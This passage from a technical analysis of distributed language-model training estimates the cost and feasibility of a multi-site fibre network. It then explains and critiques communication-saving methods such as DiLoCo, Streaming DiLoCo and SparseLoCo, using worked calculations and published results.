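The higher total of $2.7 billion is rough, because the module price comes from dividing one forecast by another and FiberLight's costs in West Texas may not apply in the eastern states. But even that total is only about 1% of what the buildings and GPUs would cost, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is affordable holds. That conclusion is less secure for small batches, because at 50 petabits per second the modules alone would cost about $14 billion.

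The estimate probably understates the cost of amplifiers too. Tulsa Today's *Connecting St. Louis and Tulsa* (2026) describes a 500-mile route with eight amplifier sites, or one for every 100 kilometres. Epoch AI's ring would need nearly 50 at that spacing. Epoch AI's article leaves amplifiers out of its total and estimates in a note that they would add $2.4 million to $4.8 million, which is $50,000 to $100,000 per site. Each site would have to boost the signal in 240 fibres, so this allows a few hundred dollars per fibre, even if none of the money went on a building or a power supply. If the true cost were 20 times higher, it would still add less than $100 million.

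### Permits, supply and broken links

Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The telecoms company Zayo is building 3,000 miles of new long-distance routes in the United States, almost exactly the length of Epoch AI's ring, and adding fibre along another 5,000 miles. In Fierce Network's *Zayo’s long-haul business is going gangbusters because of AI*, a Zayo executive calls this probably the largest new-route build announced in 25 years and puts the cost "in the billions". Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new ‘monster' customer* reports that Zayo has to get permits and deal with hundreds of municipalities. Zayo expects to finish the first routes in 2027 and the last by 2030. A single route takes less time but can still take years. Lightpath (2026) announced a 392-mile route between Columbus and Chicago in May 2026 and plans to complete it by the end of 2028.

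An AI developer could avoid much of this work by leasing fibre. Zayo plans more than 15 million miles of fibre along 8,000 miles of route, an average of nearly 1,900 strands, while Epoch AI's design needs 240. Casper (2026) reports in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* that NVIDIA is a customer in the project, and that Zayo will own the network and offer the remaining capacity to others. Leasing works best where telecoms companies already expect data centres, so a site beside a little-used power plant may still need new cable.

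Lumen, Zayo's closest rival in size, has turned down several deals to build such routes because the returns were so poor, its finance chief told Fierce Network. It is building one new route, from Seattle to Minneapolis, with a partner.

Fibre has become scarce, but its price hardly affects the total cost. The ring would use about 1.15 million kilometres of single fibre. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers are consuming fiber optic cable faster than suppliers can* gives a global price of $6.30 per kilometre, up about 70% from 2021, so the fibre would cost about $7 million. Hengtong (2026) puts the Chinese spot price in March 2026 at 83.40 yuan (about $12) per kilometre, which would raise that to about $14 million. Delivery delays are a greater problem, because large buyers wait 20 weeks and smaller ones up to a year, according to Tom's Hardware.

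Optical modules could hold up the project for longer. The ring would need about 1.7 times as many as Cignal AI expected the whole market to buy in 2026. Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that network operators spent $1.8 billion in 2025 on long-distance modules bought directly from suppliers, and the ring's modules would cost nearly as much. Manufacturers are also short of the laser chips that fast optical equipment needs. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* puts demand for fast optics within data centres about 30% above supply.

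Small transmission errors should do little harm. Epoch AI expects about one packet to be resent per exchange, which would add roughly a millisecond. A severed cable is more serious because no site can begin the next update until it has the complete gradient. One break would turn the ring into a chain, and the sites could still add up their gradients along it if the software adapted. A second break would split the sites into two groups. Epoch AI's timing doesn't allow for such interruptions, and its budget doesn't include the engineering needed to schedule work and save the model's state across 23 sites.

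### The same method on home connections

Epoch AI applies the same method to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, trained by participants who upload at 60 megabits per second. The model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, in batches of 63 million, make about 235,000 updates. In a large one-way ring each participant sends nearly twice the size of the gradient, here at 32 bits per parameter:

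time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days

time for the run = 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years.

The same link needed 42 years for the 10-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V3 is 67 times larger, and this calculation uses twice as many bits per parameter, while the number of updates is about the same. Sending 16 bits per parameter would still take more than 2,500 years. Adding participants would not help, because each would still have to send the same amount of data.

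To finish in 100 days with 5% of the time spent on exchanges, each participant would need to send about 23 terabits per second, nearly 400,000 times the speed of the home connection. A single pair of fibres in the 10-gigawatt design carries more than twice that. A business connection would also be too slow. Epoch AI calculates that a machine with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and a delay of 100 milliseconds could send the gradient of a 560-million-parameter model in one second. A home user could handle a model of about the same size if each exchange could take ten minutes.

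Ordinary data parallelism can therefore link sites that have dedicated fibre, provided that training works with very large batches, but it fails over the internet for any large model. Even if computation took no time, a 100-day training run of DeepSeek-V3's size over home connections would have to cut its traffic about 20,000-fold.

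## Synchronising less often: local training and DiLoCo

The most direct way to cut traffic is to exchange results less often. Each replica makes H updates on its own share of the data before the replicas combine their results. For the earlier 10-billion-parameter run over a home connection, one exchange every 100 updates would cut the uploading time from 42 years to 154 days, and one every 500 would cut it to about a month. But the replicas drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model usually comes out somewhat worse than one trained with an exchange after every update, and the method's usefulness depends on how much worse.

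### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Mangasarian and Solodov described a version of the idea in 1993. In 2017, McMahan and colleagues used it to train a shared model on mobile phones without collecting the data stored on them. The simplest form is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters at every step. In local SGD, each of K workers takes H steps alone, and then all of them replace their parameters with the average across workers. If H is 1, this is ordinary data parallelism.

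Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that the method can use computation as efficiently as data parallelism on strongly convex problems, where the loss surface has a single valley. K workers make progress K times as fast as one, as long as H grows no faster than

√(T / (K × b)),

where T is the number of steps and b is the number of examples each worker uses per step. The proof works by showing that the workers stay close to their average. The limit it puts on their squared distance from that average grows with the square of H, which is why H cannot be too large.

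For convex problems, eight workers each taking 250,000 steps on one example at a time could average their models every 177 steps, ignoring constant factors. Neural networks are not convex, and Stich cites a stricter limit for non-convex problems of T^(1/4) / K^(3/4), where T is the number of steps and K the number of workers. This gives about 5 steps. DiLoCo uses intervals of up to 500 steps and sometimes longer, so the evidence for it is experimental.

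### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made two changes to local SGD. Each replica trains with AdamW, and a second optimiser takes the place of plain averaging. One round has five steps:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Replica m makes H updates with AdamW on its own data and ends at θₘ.
3. It computes the difference Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
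4. The replicas average their differences with an all-reduce, which gives Δ.
5. Every replica applies the same outer step to θ, and the next round begins.

The outer step treats Δ as if it were a gradient. Subtracting it moves θ towards the places where the replicas ended up. The step also uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past differences, starting at zero:

v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

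θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v).

A momentum of 0.9 and an outer learning rate of 0.7 worked best in the 2023 experiments. Plain averaging and an Adam-type outer optimiser both did worse. The replicas send only the changes in their parameters over the slow link, and each keeps its AdamW state local. Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism, but it happens only once every H steps.

Take a model with two parameters and two replicas, A and B, in their first round:

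| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value at the start | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| A after H updates | 0.900 | 0.560 |
| B after H updates | 0.940 | 0.460 |
| Difference for A | 0.100 | −0.060 |
| Difference for B | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Average difference, Δ | 0.080 | −0.010 |
| New shared value | 0.894 | 0.513 |

In the first round v equals Δ, so the step is 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times the average difference. Both replicas lowered the first parameter, and the outer step lowers it further than either did. They moved the second parameter in opposite directions, so most of their movement cancels out. Momentum increases the step when the replicas keep moving a parameter in the same direction. If the average difference for the first parameter were 0.080 again in the next round, the step would grow from 0.106 to 0.152. If it stayed the same for many rounds, the step would approach seven times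 the average difference.

DiLoCo needs moderately more memory than ordinary training. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers per parameter (the parameter and two running averages), and DiLoCo adds the shared copy and v, for a total of five.

### What the replicas lose by training apart

In data parallelism, every machine computes its gradient at the same point, so the average is the gradient of a larger batch. In DiLoCo, A and B compute gradients at the same point only for the first update of a round. After that, their points differ, so the average of their end points is not guaranteed to be a good model. If A has moved into one valley of the loss surface and B into another, the average may lie on the ridge between them.

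*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) found that the replicas' differences pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, started near 0.1, stayed close to 0 for most of training and ended near −0.1. When differences of equal length are unrelated, their average is 71% of that length for two replicas and 35% for eight. This may be why larger numbers of replicas work best with a higher outer learning rate.

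A second drawback is the amount of data each outer step uses. In the main 2023 experiment, eight replicas each made 500 updates on batches of 524,288 tokens, so a single outer step drew on 2.1 billion tokens. Douillard and colleagues point out that this is too much data for one step to use efficiently. Giving each replica smaller batches would not fix the problem, because its updates would become unstable.

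That experiment used a 150-million-parameter model that had already trained for 24,000 updates. The table compares ways of continuing its training. Perplexity measures prediction error (it is the exponential of the loss), so lower is better.

| Method | Compute | Updates in sequence | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 64,000 | 0 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 64,000 | 64,000 | 15.30 |
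| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 64,000 | 128 | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many updates | 8× | 512,000 | 0 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat the large-batch run with 500 times fewer exchanges, and the 2023 paper's abstract bases its claim of equal performance on this comparison. The small-batch run in the last row did better still with the same compute, but would take eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore made better use of parallel machines than large-batch training did, but used its total compute less efficiently than the longer run.

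Synchronising the replicas every 1,000 updates instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Whether the replicas trained on similar or different kinds of text also made little difference to the final model. The models in these tests had 60 to 400 million parameters.

### Streaming DiLoCo: fragments, overlap and smaller numbers

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent, but not the size of each exchange. The link is idle for H updates, then has to carry the whole model at once while the replicas wait. A slow link is therefore busy for less of the run, but the link must still be fast to keep each wait short. Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 version, reduces both total and peak traffic.

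Streaming DiLoCo first divides the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanges them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, workers exchange the first fragment after updates 100, 200 and so on, and the second after updates 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 updates between exchanges. The total traffic is unchanged, but the peak is divided by the number of fragments. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so its peak is an eighth as high.

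The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the averaged result arrives, a few updates later, the local copy of the fragment has changed, so the replica blends the two:

fragment ← α × local copy + (1 − α) × new shared copy.

With α = 0.5, each copy has equal weight. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten updates raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues advise a delay of at most five updates, because longer delays save little more time. They used a delay of one in their main experiments.

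Finally, the replicas send each difference as a four-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for the size. They add the numbers up at 32-bit precision after receiving them.

The team simulated the link speed needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on two replicas, with H = 100 and 4.9 seconds of computing per update. The columns show the link speeds at which the chips would spend 50% and 95% of their time computing.

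| Method | 50% of time computing | 95% of time computing |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 184 Gbit/s | 391 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo | 3.0 Gbit/s | 49 Gbit/s |
| With fragments | 2.4 Gbit/s | 11 Gbit/s |
| With fragments and overlap | 1.7 Gbit/s | 5.2 Gbit/s |
| With fragments, overlap and four-bit numbers | 0.5 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s |

Plain DiLoCo sends a hundredth of the data, but at 95% it needs an eighth of the link speed, because its traffic comes in bursts. The last row is close to the lowest speed possible. Spread evenly over a round, the exchange needs

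100 billion × 4 bits / (100 × 4.9 seconds) ≈ 0.8 gigabits per second.

The formula also shows that the required link speed depends on how fast the replica is. A replica with a tenth of the chips would take ten times as long per update, so it could use a link a tenth as fast.

Quality held up in the real training runs, at least with two replicas. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45 with both Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism. Streaming DiLoCo sent 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for data parallelism. Synchronising less often cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits per number cut it by another factor of four. The team estimates that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with data parallelism. The largest model in the paper, with 4 billion parameters, reached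 a loss of 2.26 with Streaming DiLoCo and 2.25 with data parallelism.

The overlap may not work without the fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a delay of five updates, training diverged after about 900 steps at H = 100 and after about 500 steps at H = 30. Google DeepMind had not released its code, so the team rebuilt the method from the published paper and checked the details with its authors. The team concluded that the fragments are crucial for stability, presumably because the late results then affect only a few layers at a time.

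These savings are not enough for the home connection. Exchanging every 500 updates at four bits per number would cut the traffic of a run the size of DeepSeek-V3 by a factor of 4,000. That is a fifth of the reduction needed to finish in 100 days, so uploading would still take some 15 months.

They are more than enough for linked data centres. Even at 16 bits per number, with H = 100 and the transfers spread over the whole interval, the 10-gigawatt design would need 2.4 terabits per second, about a twentieth of what one pair of fibres can carry.

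### How the replica penalty changes with scale

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how much model quality is lost by training with replicas at different scales. They trained seven sizes of model, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, searching for the best learning rates and batch size for each combination. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, on up to four replicas, using settings extrapolated from the smaller ones. H was 30 throughout, and every model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The replicas split one overall batch between them, so every method used the same total compute, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one from 2023.

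The table gives the difference in loss from data parallelism.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not trained |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not trained |

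(The paper prints +0.18% for four replicas at 4 billion parameters, but the losses beside it, 2.230 and 2.224, give +0.27%.)

These gaps look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with scale that they correspond to a good deal of compute. In the fit for data parallelism, loss is proportional to parameters to the power −0.0953. Compute grows as the square of the parameters when tokens grow with them, so

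replica penalty = (loss ratio)^(2 / 0.0953).

Offsetting a 1% higher loss therefore takes about 23% more compute. By this measure, training with eight replicas takes 2.2 times the compute at 35 million parameters and 1.25 times at 2.4 billion. Training with four replicas takes 1.5 times the compute at the smaller size and 1.06 times at the larger.

However, data parallelism may be too weak a baseline. DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication, but its outer step still improves the model, and anyone training at a single site could use it. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas need 1.35 times as much compute as one. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas appear to need no extra compute compared with either data parallelism or one-replica DiLoCo.

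DiLoCo's loss penalty clearly shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo keeps improving relative to data parallelism. Their separate fits for the two methods imply that DiLoCo with four replicas would match data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters and have a 0.35% lower loss at 10 billion. In the actual 10-billion-parameter run, however, its loss was 0.29% higher. The team calls its predictions accurate to within a few percent, which is true of the loss itself, but the fit for data parallelism was off by about 3% at 10 billion parameters, ten times the gap between the methods.

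An imperfect choice of learning rate or batch size could explain the difference. At 10 billion parameters, the loss with one replica was 2.103 or 2.086, depending on which of two fits supplied those settings. That 0.8% spread is larger than any of the gaps at that size, so the last two rows of the table cannot show whether the penalty has stopped falling.

DiLoCo's best batch size grows with the number of replicas. In the joint fit, it is proportional to parameters^0.47 × replicas^0.34. In the separate fits, the best batch for a 10-billion-parameter model is about twice the data-parallel size with one replica and 4.5 times with eight. DiLoCo's performance also suffers less than data-parallel training's does when the batch is larger than the best size. Larger batches could raise the limits on run size described earlier. However, the comparison is only with AdamW, and Muon also tolerates larger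 batches, so the gains from DiLoCo and Muon may overlap.

Doubling the number of replicas raises the best overall batch size by only 27%, so each replica's batch shrinks by 37%.

For an operator with its own sites, even a small penalty can cost more than the fibre that would avoid it. In the 10-gigawatt design, 6% more buildings and GPUs would cost about $14 billion, five times as much as the network. DiLoCo makes sense for such an operator mainly if the fibre would arrive too late, or if the operator can group its sites into two replicas and exchange gradients within each group after every update.

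### Would 10,000 replicas cost six times the compute?

Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that going from one replica to eight costs about 1.5 times the compute. It adds that, "naively", 10,000 replicas would cost about six times as much. The two numbers fit a power law:

8^0.195 = 1.5 and 10,000^0.195 = 6.

The figure of 1.5 is reasonable for the models in the study. At 550 million parameters, training with eight replicas took 1.5 times as much compute as training with one. The figure of 6 depends heavily on which measurement the extrapolation starts from. Each row below starts from a penalty at eight replicas and extends it with the same kind of power law.

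| Starting point | 8 replicas | 10,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's reading | 1.5× | 6× |
| Joint fit by Charles and colleagues | 1.6× | 9× |
| Models with 35 million parameters | 2.3× | 37× |
| Models with 2.4 billion parameters | 1.35× | 4× |

All four rows extrapolate to 1,250 times more replicas than the study tested, and the power law is a guess. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas on held-out data. The most accurate one puts the number of replicas into the exponent of model size. If that formula matched the gap between one and eight replicas, it would imply that larger models are worse than smaller ones at 10,000 replicas. That result is implausible, and it shows that tests with at most eight replicas reveal little about training with 10,000.

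A more practical obstacle is that each replica's share of the batch shrinks as replicas are added. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the best overall batch size the fits predict for 10,000 replicas would give each one less than a single 2,048-token sequence per update. Training would therefore need a larger batch than is efficient, and the power law does not account for this inefficiency.

The one older test with many replicas, from the 2023 experiments, had discouraging results. Going from 8 to 64 replicas used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95. A single replica reached 14.72 with an eighth of the 64-replica run's compute, so the compute penalty for using 64 replicas was more than eightfold. The power law with exponent 0.195 gives a penalty of 2.3 times. The test exaggerates the problem because it used a small model, with 150 million parameters, and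 each replica processed a full batch instead of a share of one.

Synchronising less often further increases the compute needed. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 comes from runs with H = 30, but training over the internet needs longer intervals. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments at one billion parameters, going from H = 30 to H = 100 raised the loss from 2.48 to 2.50 with two replicas and from 2.50 to 2.53 with four. By the conversion above, that is equivalent to roughly 20% to 30% more compute, though the estimate is imprecise because the losses are given to only two decimal places. The gap in loss between four replicas and data parallelism shrinks with longer training, from 0.06 on 25 billion tokens to 0.02 on 250 billion.

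The penalty for 10,000 replicas could therefore be sixfold, but there is little evidence either way. A forecast should treat the penalty as small for two to four replicas, moderate for eight and unknown for thousands. A training run over the internet could partly avoid the problem by having several machines share each replica, so that it needs fewer replicas than machines.

### Newer methods

Several groups published changes to DiLoCo in 2026 that address its main weaknesses. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) deals with the loss of quality when there are many replicas. It compares averaging the replicas' differences to model merging, in which developers combine several specialised versions of a model into one. Merging also gets worse as the number of models grows, because their changes conflict, and researchers have developed methods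 to limit the damage.

Methods that drop part of each difference did not help. The most successful method, Iso-C, adds up the differences for each matrix of parameters and then gives every direction in the sum the same strength. Muon does much the same to ordinary updates. Horoi and colleagues added Nesterov momentum to Iso-C and called the result IsoLoCo. IsoLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo at equal compute, and its advantage grew with the number of replicas, up to the maximum tested of 128. With 32 replicas or more, the best results came from also using Muon inside each replica.

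This is the most relevant of the new results for internet training because it improves performance under the conditions where DiLoCo is weak. However, the models had only 178 million to 1 billion parameters, and IsoLoCo narrows the gap to data parallelism without closing it. A faster version of the calculation raises the loss by about 0.45%, which the team calls negligible. If the earlier conversion holds for these models, that increase is equivalent to losing about 10% of the compute.

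*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove the waiting without using outdated results. A simple way to avoid waiting for an exchange is to apply each averaged difference one round late, but this makes training worse because the model has changed in the meantime. In another method, Eager DiLoCo, each replica replaces its own part of the late average with its newest difference. This helps, but the replicas then apply different updates and can drift apart.

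LACCO keeps two copies of the shared parameters, a main copy and a lookahead copy, and alternates between them:

1. The replicas make H updates starting from the main copy. Meanwhile, the exchange of the differences from the previous lookahead stage finishes, and the replicas use the result to build a new lookahead copy.
2. They make H updates starting from the new lookahead copy. Meanwhile, the exchange from step 1 finishes. The replicas average its result with the previous lookahead result and use that to update the main copy.

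Each exchange can therefore take up to H updates to finish, compared with about five in Streaming DiLoCo, and all replicas apply the same outer step. But the main copy moves only once every 2H updates, and half of the information behind each move comes from the lookahead copy, which is only an estimate of the main one. LACCO reached a lower loss than Delayed and Eager DiLoCo on models of up to 500 million parameters with up to 16 replicas. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues leave the problem of slow and failing machines to later work, but Google's Decoupled DiLoCo addresses it.

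An all-reduce also requires every replica to take part, so one slow connection holds up all the others. In gossip training, each replica exchanges parameters with only a few others, and information spreads through the group over many rounds. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) pairs replicas with new random partners in every round and reduces the size of their messages. Each replica sends only the parameters that have changed most and stores the changes it left out so that they can count towards a later message. SparseLoCo applies similar compression to DiLoCo.

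With 16 replicas, each replica in a ring all-reduce sends 1.875 numbers per model parameter. In SPICE, a replica can send 6.25% of its parameters to two partners or 3.125% to four. Either way, it sends 0.125 numbers per parameter, 15 times fewer, plus a 12-bit label for each number to identify the parameter. As the group grows, a replica can contact more partners and send less to each.

In the main test, SPICE trained a 134-million-parameter model on 2.7 billion tokens with 32 replicas and reached a lower loss than the other gossip methods, some of which sent more data. It also kept most of its speed when some connections slowed down temporarily. The test used less than a thousandth of the compute of the 10-billion-parameter runs by Charles and colleagues, so it provides little evidence about whether gossip would work for a large model.

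## Sending less data: compression and splitting the model

Even with four-bit numbers, DiLoCo would keep a home connection uploading for about 15 months in a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Developers can shrink each exchange much further by having each replica leave out most of its numbers and make up for them in later exchanges. But every DiLoCo replica still has to hold a complete copy of the model, and no home computer could hold DeepSeek-V3 in memory during training. To train such a model on small machines, developers must split it between them, and the machines must then exchange a different kind of data.

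### Fewer bits, fewer numbers and error feedback

Quantisation uses fewer bits for each number. With two bits, for example, the sender rounds each number to the nearest of four values. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the k furthest from zero (called top-k), and the receiver treats the others as zero. Error feedback partly compensates for the information lost in both methods. The sender stores the difference between the full update and the compressed version it sent, then adds that difference to its next update.

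Suppose a replica trains a model with four parameters. In each round it may send one number, rounded to −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 or 0.6.

| Round | New difference | With the stored remainder added | Message | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, −0.30, 0.10, 0.20) | (0.50, −0.30, 0.10, 0.20) | First entry: 0.6 | (−0.10, −0.30, 0.10, 0.20) |
| 2 | (0.30, −0.20, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.20, −0.50, 0.20, 0.25) | Second entry: −0.6 | (0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25) |
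| 3 | (0.30, −0.20, 0.10, 0.15) | (0.50, −0.10, 0.30, 0.40) | First entry: 0.6 | (−0.10, −0.10, 0.30, 0.40) |

Over the three rounds, the differences add up to (1.10, −0.70, 0.30, 0.40), and the replica has sent a total of (1.2, −0.6, 0, 0). The last remainder equals the first total minus the second. Without error feedback, the replica would have sent the first entry every time, because it was the largest in every round, and the decrease in the second parameter would never have reached the other replicas.

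Four 16-bit numbers take 64 bits, while each message in the example takes four bits, two for the value and two for its position. In a real model, the positions take more bits than the values. Identifying one number in a block of 4,096 requires a 12-bit label, six times the size of a two-bit value.

### DeMo: compressing every update

DeMo, a method from Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, exchanges data after every update, as ordinary data parallelism does. Instead of gradients, the workers send compressed momentum, a running total of past gradients. One update has five steps:

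1. Each worker adds its own gradient to its own momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. This transform, which JPEG files also use, rewrites a block as a sum of fixed wave patterns of different strengths.
3. It sends the k strongest patterns in each block.
4. It subtracts the patterns it has sent from its momentum.
5. The workers add up the patterns from all of them, turn the result back into ordinary numbers, and move every parameter up or down by the same amount, depending on the sign of its number.

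Step 4 is a form of error feedback that needs no extra memory, because the momentum holds the remainder. When Peng and colleagues left the step out, the workers kept selecting the same patterns and training got worse. Subtracting a fifth of what a worker had sent gave better results than subtracting all of it.

They trained models with 320 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 GPUs. With k = 16, each GPU training the larger model sent 55 megabytes per update, compared with 2,417 megabytes for data parallelism with AdamW, a 44-fold reduction. The model scored 47% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 43% for AdamW. Each GPU sent only 16 of every 4,096 numbers, or one in 256, but the reduction was smaller than 256-fold because each number sent took about 12 bytes with its label, while an uncompressed number took two.

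The result on model quality is less certain. Peng and colleagues lacked the resources to tune AdamW on full-length runs, so they took its learning rates from earlier work. When another team tuned both methods for a 512-million-parameter model, AdamW reached a lower loss (2.69) than DeMo (2.83).

### SparseLoCo: compressing DiLoCo's exchanges

That team was Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, who wanted to combine top-k with DiLoCo's long intervals. Simply adding top-k to DiLoCo made the model much worse, even with error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that get through. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and relies on the stored remainder instead:

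1. Each replica makes H updates with AdamW and computes its difference Δ from the shared parameters, as in DiLoCo.
2. It multiplies its stored remainder by 0.95 and adds Δ.
3. In each block of 64 × 64 numbers, it picks the k entries furthest from zero and rounds them to two bits.
4. It subtracts these rounded values from the sum in step 2 and stores the result as the new remainder.
5. The replicas collect one another's messages, average them, and subtract the average, times an outer learning rate, from the shared parameters.

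The remainder can replace the momentum because the two are nearly the same. DiLoCo's momentum is a running total of past differences, and it is mathematically equivalent for each replica to keep its own total and for the replicas to average the results. SparseLoCo's remainder is such a total without its largest entries, which the replica has just sent. In a test of DiLoCo with eight replicas, Sarfi and colleagues removed the largest 25% of entries from each replica's momentum total after every round. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without outer momentum.

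Sending the largest 3.12% of entries worked much better than sending a random 3.12%, with a loss of 2.70 instead of 2.98. Two bits per value did as well as 32, but one bit raised the loss to 4.79.

The next table compares the methods on a 512-million-parameter model, with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. The totals are message size times the number of exchanges.

| Method | One message | Exchanges | Total per replica | Loss |
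|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with AdamW | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3.12% of entries | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo sent about 890 times less data than data parallelism. By the earlier conversion from loss to compute, closing its small gap to AdamW would take about 8% more compute, and closing DiLoCo's would take about 70% more. However, the AdamW run would probably have reached a lower loss for the same compute with smaller batches, since its batches of 4.2 million tokens were about the critical size for a run of this length.

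SparseLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo shrinks in the largest controlled test, which had 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and H = 50. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, DiLoCo 2.37 and AdamW 2.34. SparseLoCo's gap to AdamW corresponds to roughly 20% more compute. Compression also doesn't remove the penalty for using more replicas. With 32 replicas and H = 50, the 512-million-parameter model reached 2.88 with SparseLoCo and 2.93 with DiLoCo. If the same conversion from loss to compute holds there, SparseLoCo needed about four times as much compute as AdamW, and DiLoCo six times.

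### Longer intervals need fuller messages

If each message is C times smaller and replicas exchange messages only every H updates, total traffic falls by a factor of C × H. The largest example is the 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained over the internet with SparseLoCo. Each replica sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, with two bits for the value and 12 for the position. They report a compression of more than 146-fold, which matches a comparison with 32-bit numbers:

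(4,096 × 32 bits) / (64 × 14 bits) = 146.

The compression would be 73-fold compared with 16-bit numbers. With H = 30, the run sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had exchanged 32-bit numbers after every update.

The best share of entries to send rises with the interval, so the two savings are not independent. After more local updates, a difference reflects more text, and more of its entries carry useful information. The table uses results from Sarfi and colleagues for the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. The traffic columns assume the shortest possible position labels.

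| H | Best share of entries | Bits per parameter per exchange | Bits per parameter per update | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.12% | 0.26 | 0.017 | 2.70 |
| 50 | 12.5% | 0.79 | 0.016 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 25% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 2.82 |

Raising H from 15 to 100 cut traffic by only about a quarter, and the loss got worse. A developer could keep sending 3.12% of entries and cut traffic by the full factor of 6.7, but then the loss would be 2.96. Once messages are this sparse, the main benefit of a longer interval is waiting for the network less often.

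By this measure, the Covenant-72B run compressed too much. It sent 1.56% of entries at H = 30. In the small model, sending that share gave a loss of 2.74 at H = 15 and 2.89 at H = 50, both clearly worse than the best results in the table. Larger models may tolerate sparser messages, but nobody has trained a 72-billion-parameter model on the same data without compression, so no one knows how much compression raised the loss.

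Sparse messages are also harder to add up. In a ring all-reduce, the running total stays the same size as it passes from machine to machine. Replicas that send different entries produce a total with more entries than any one message, so in the Covenant-72B run each replica downloaded all the other messages and added them up itself. One message came to

72 billion × 64/4,096 × 14 bits ≈ 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes.

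With 20 replicas, each had to download 19 of these, about 37 gigabytes in total. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds, after 20 minutes of computing, on links limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. But at those speeds, the upload alone would take over two minutes and the download ten. Downloading 37 gigabytes in 70 seconds requires more than 4 gigabits per second, so the limits may have been in megabytes. If they were in megabits, the GPUs would have computed for about two thirds of the time, not the reported 94.5%.

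Each replica has to download more data as more replicas join. At about 150 replicas, each would download as much per exchange as in an ordinary 16-bit ring all-reduce. A run with thousands of replicas would therefore need some machine to add up the messages before they reach the replicas.

For the run the size of DeepSeek-V3, the Covenant-72B settings would shorten the uploading to

(235,000 / 30) exchanges × (671 billion × 0.22 bits) / 60 megabits per second ≈ 7 months.

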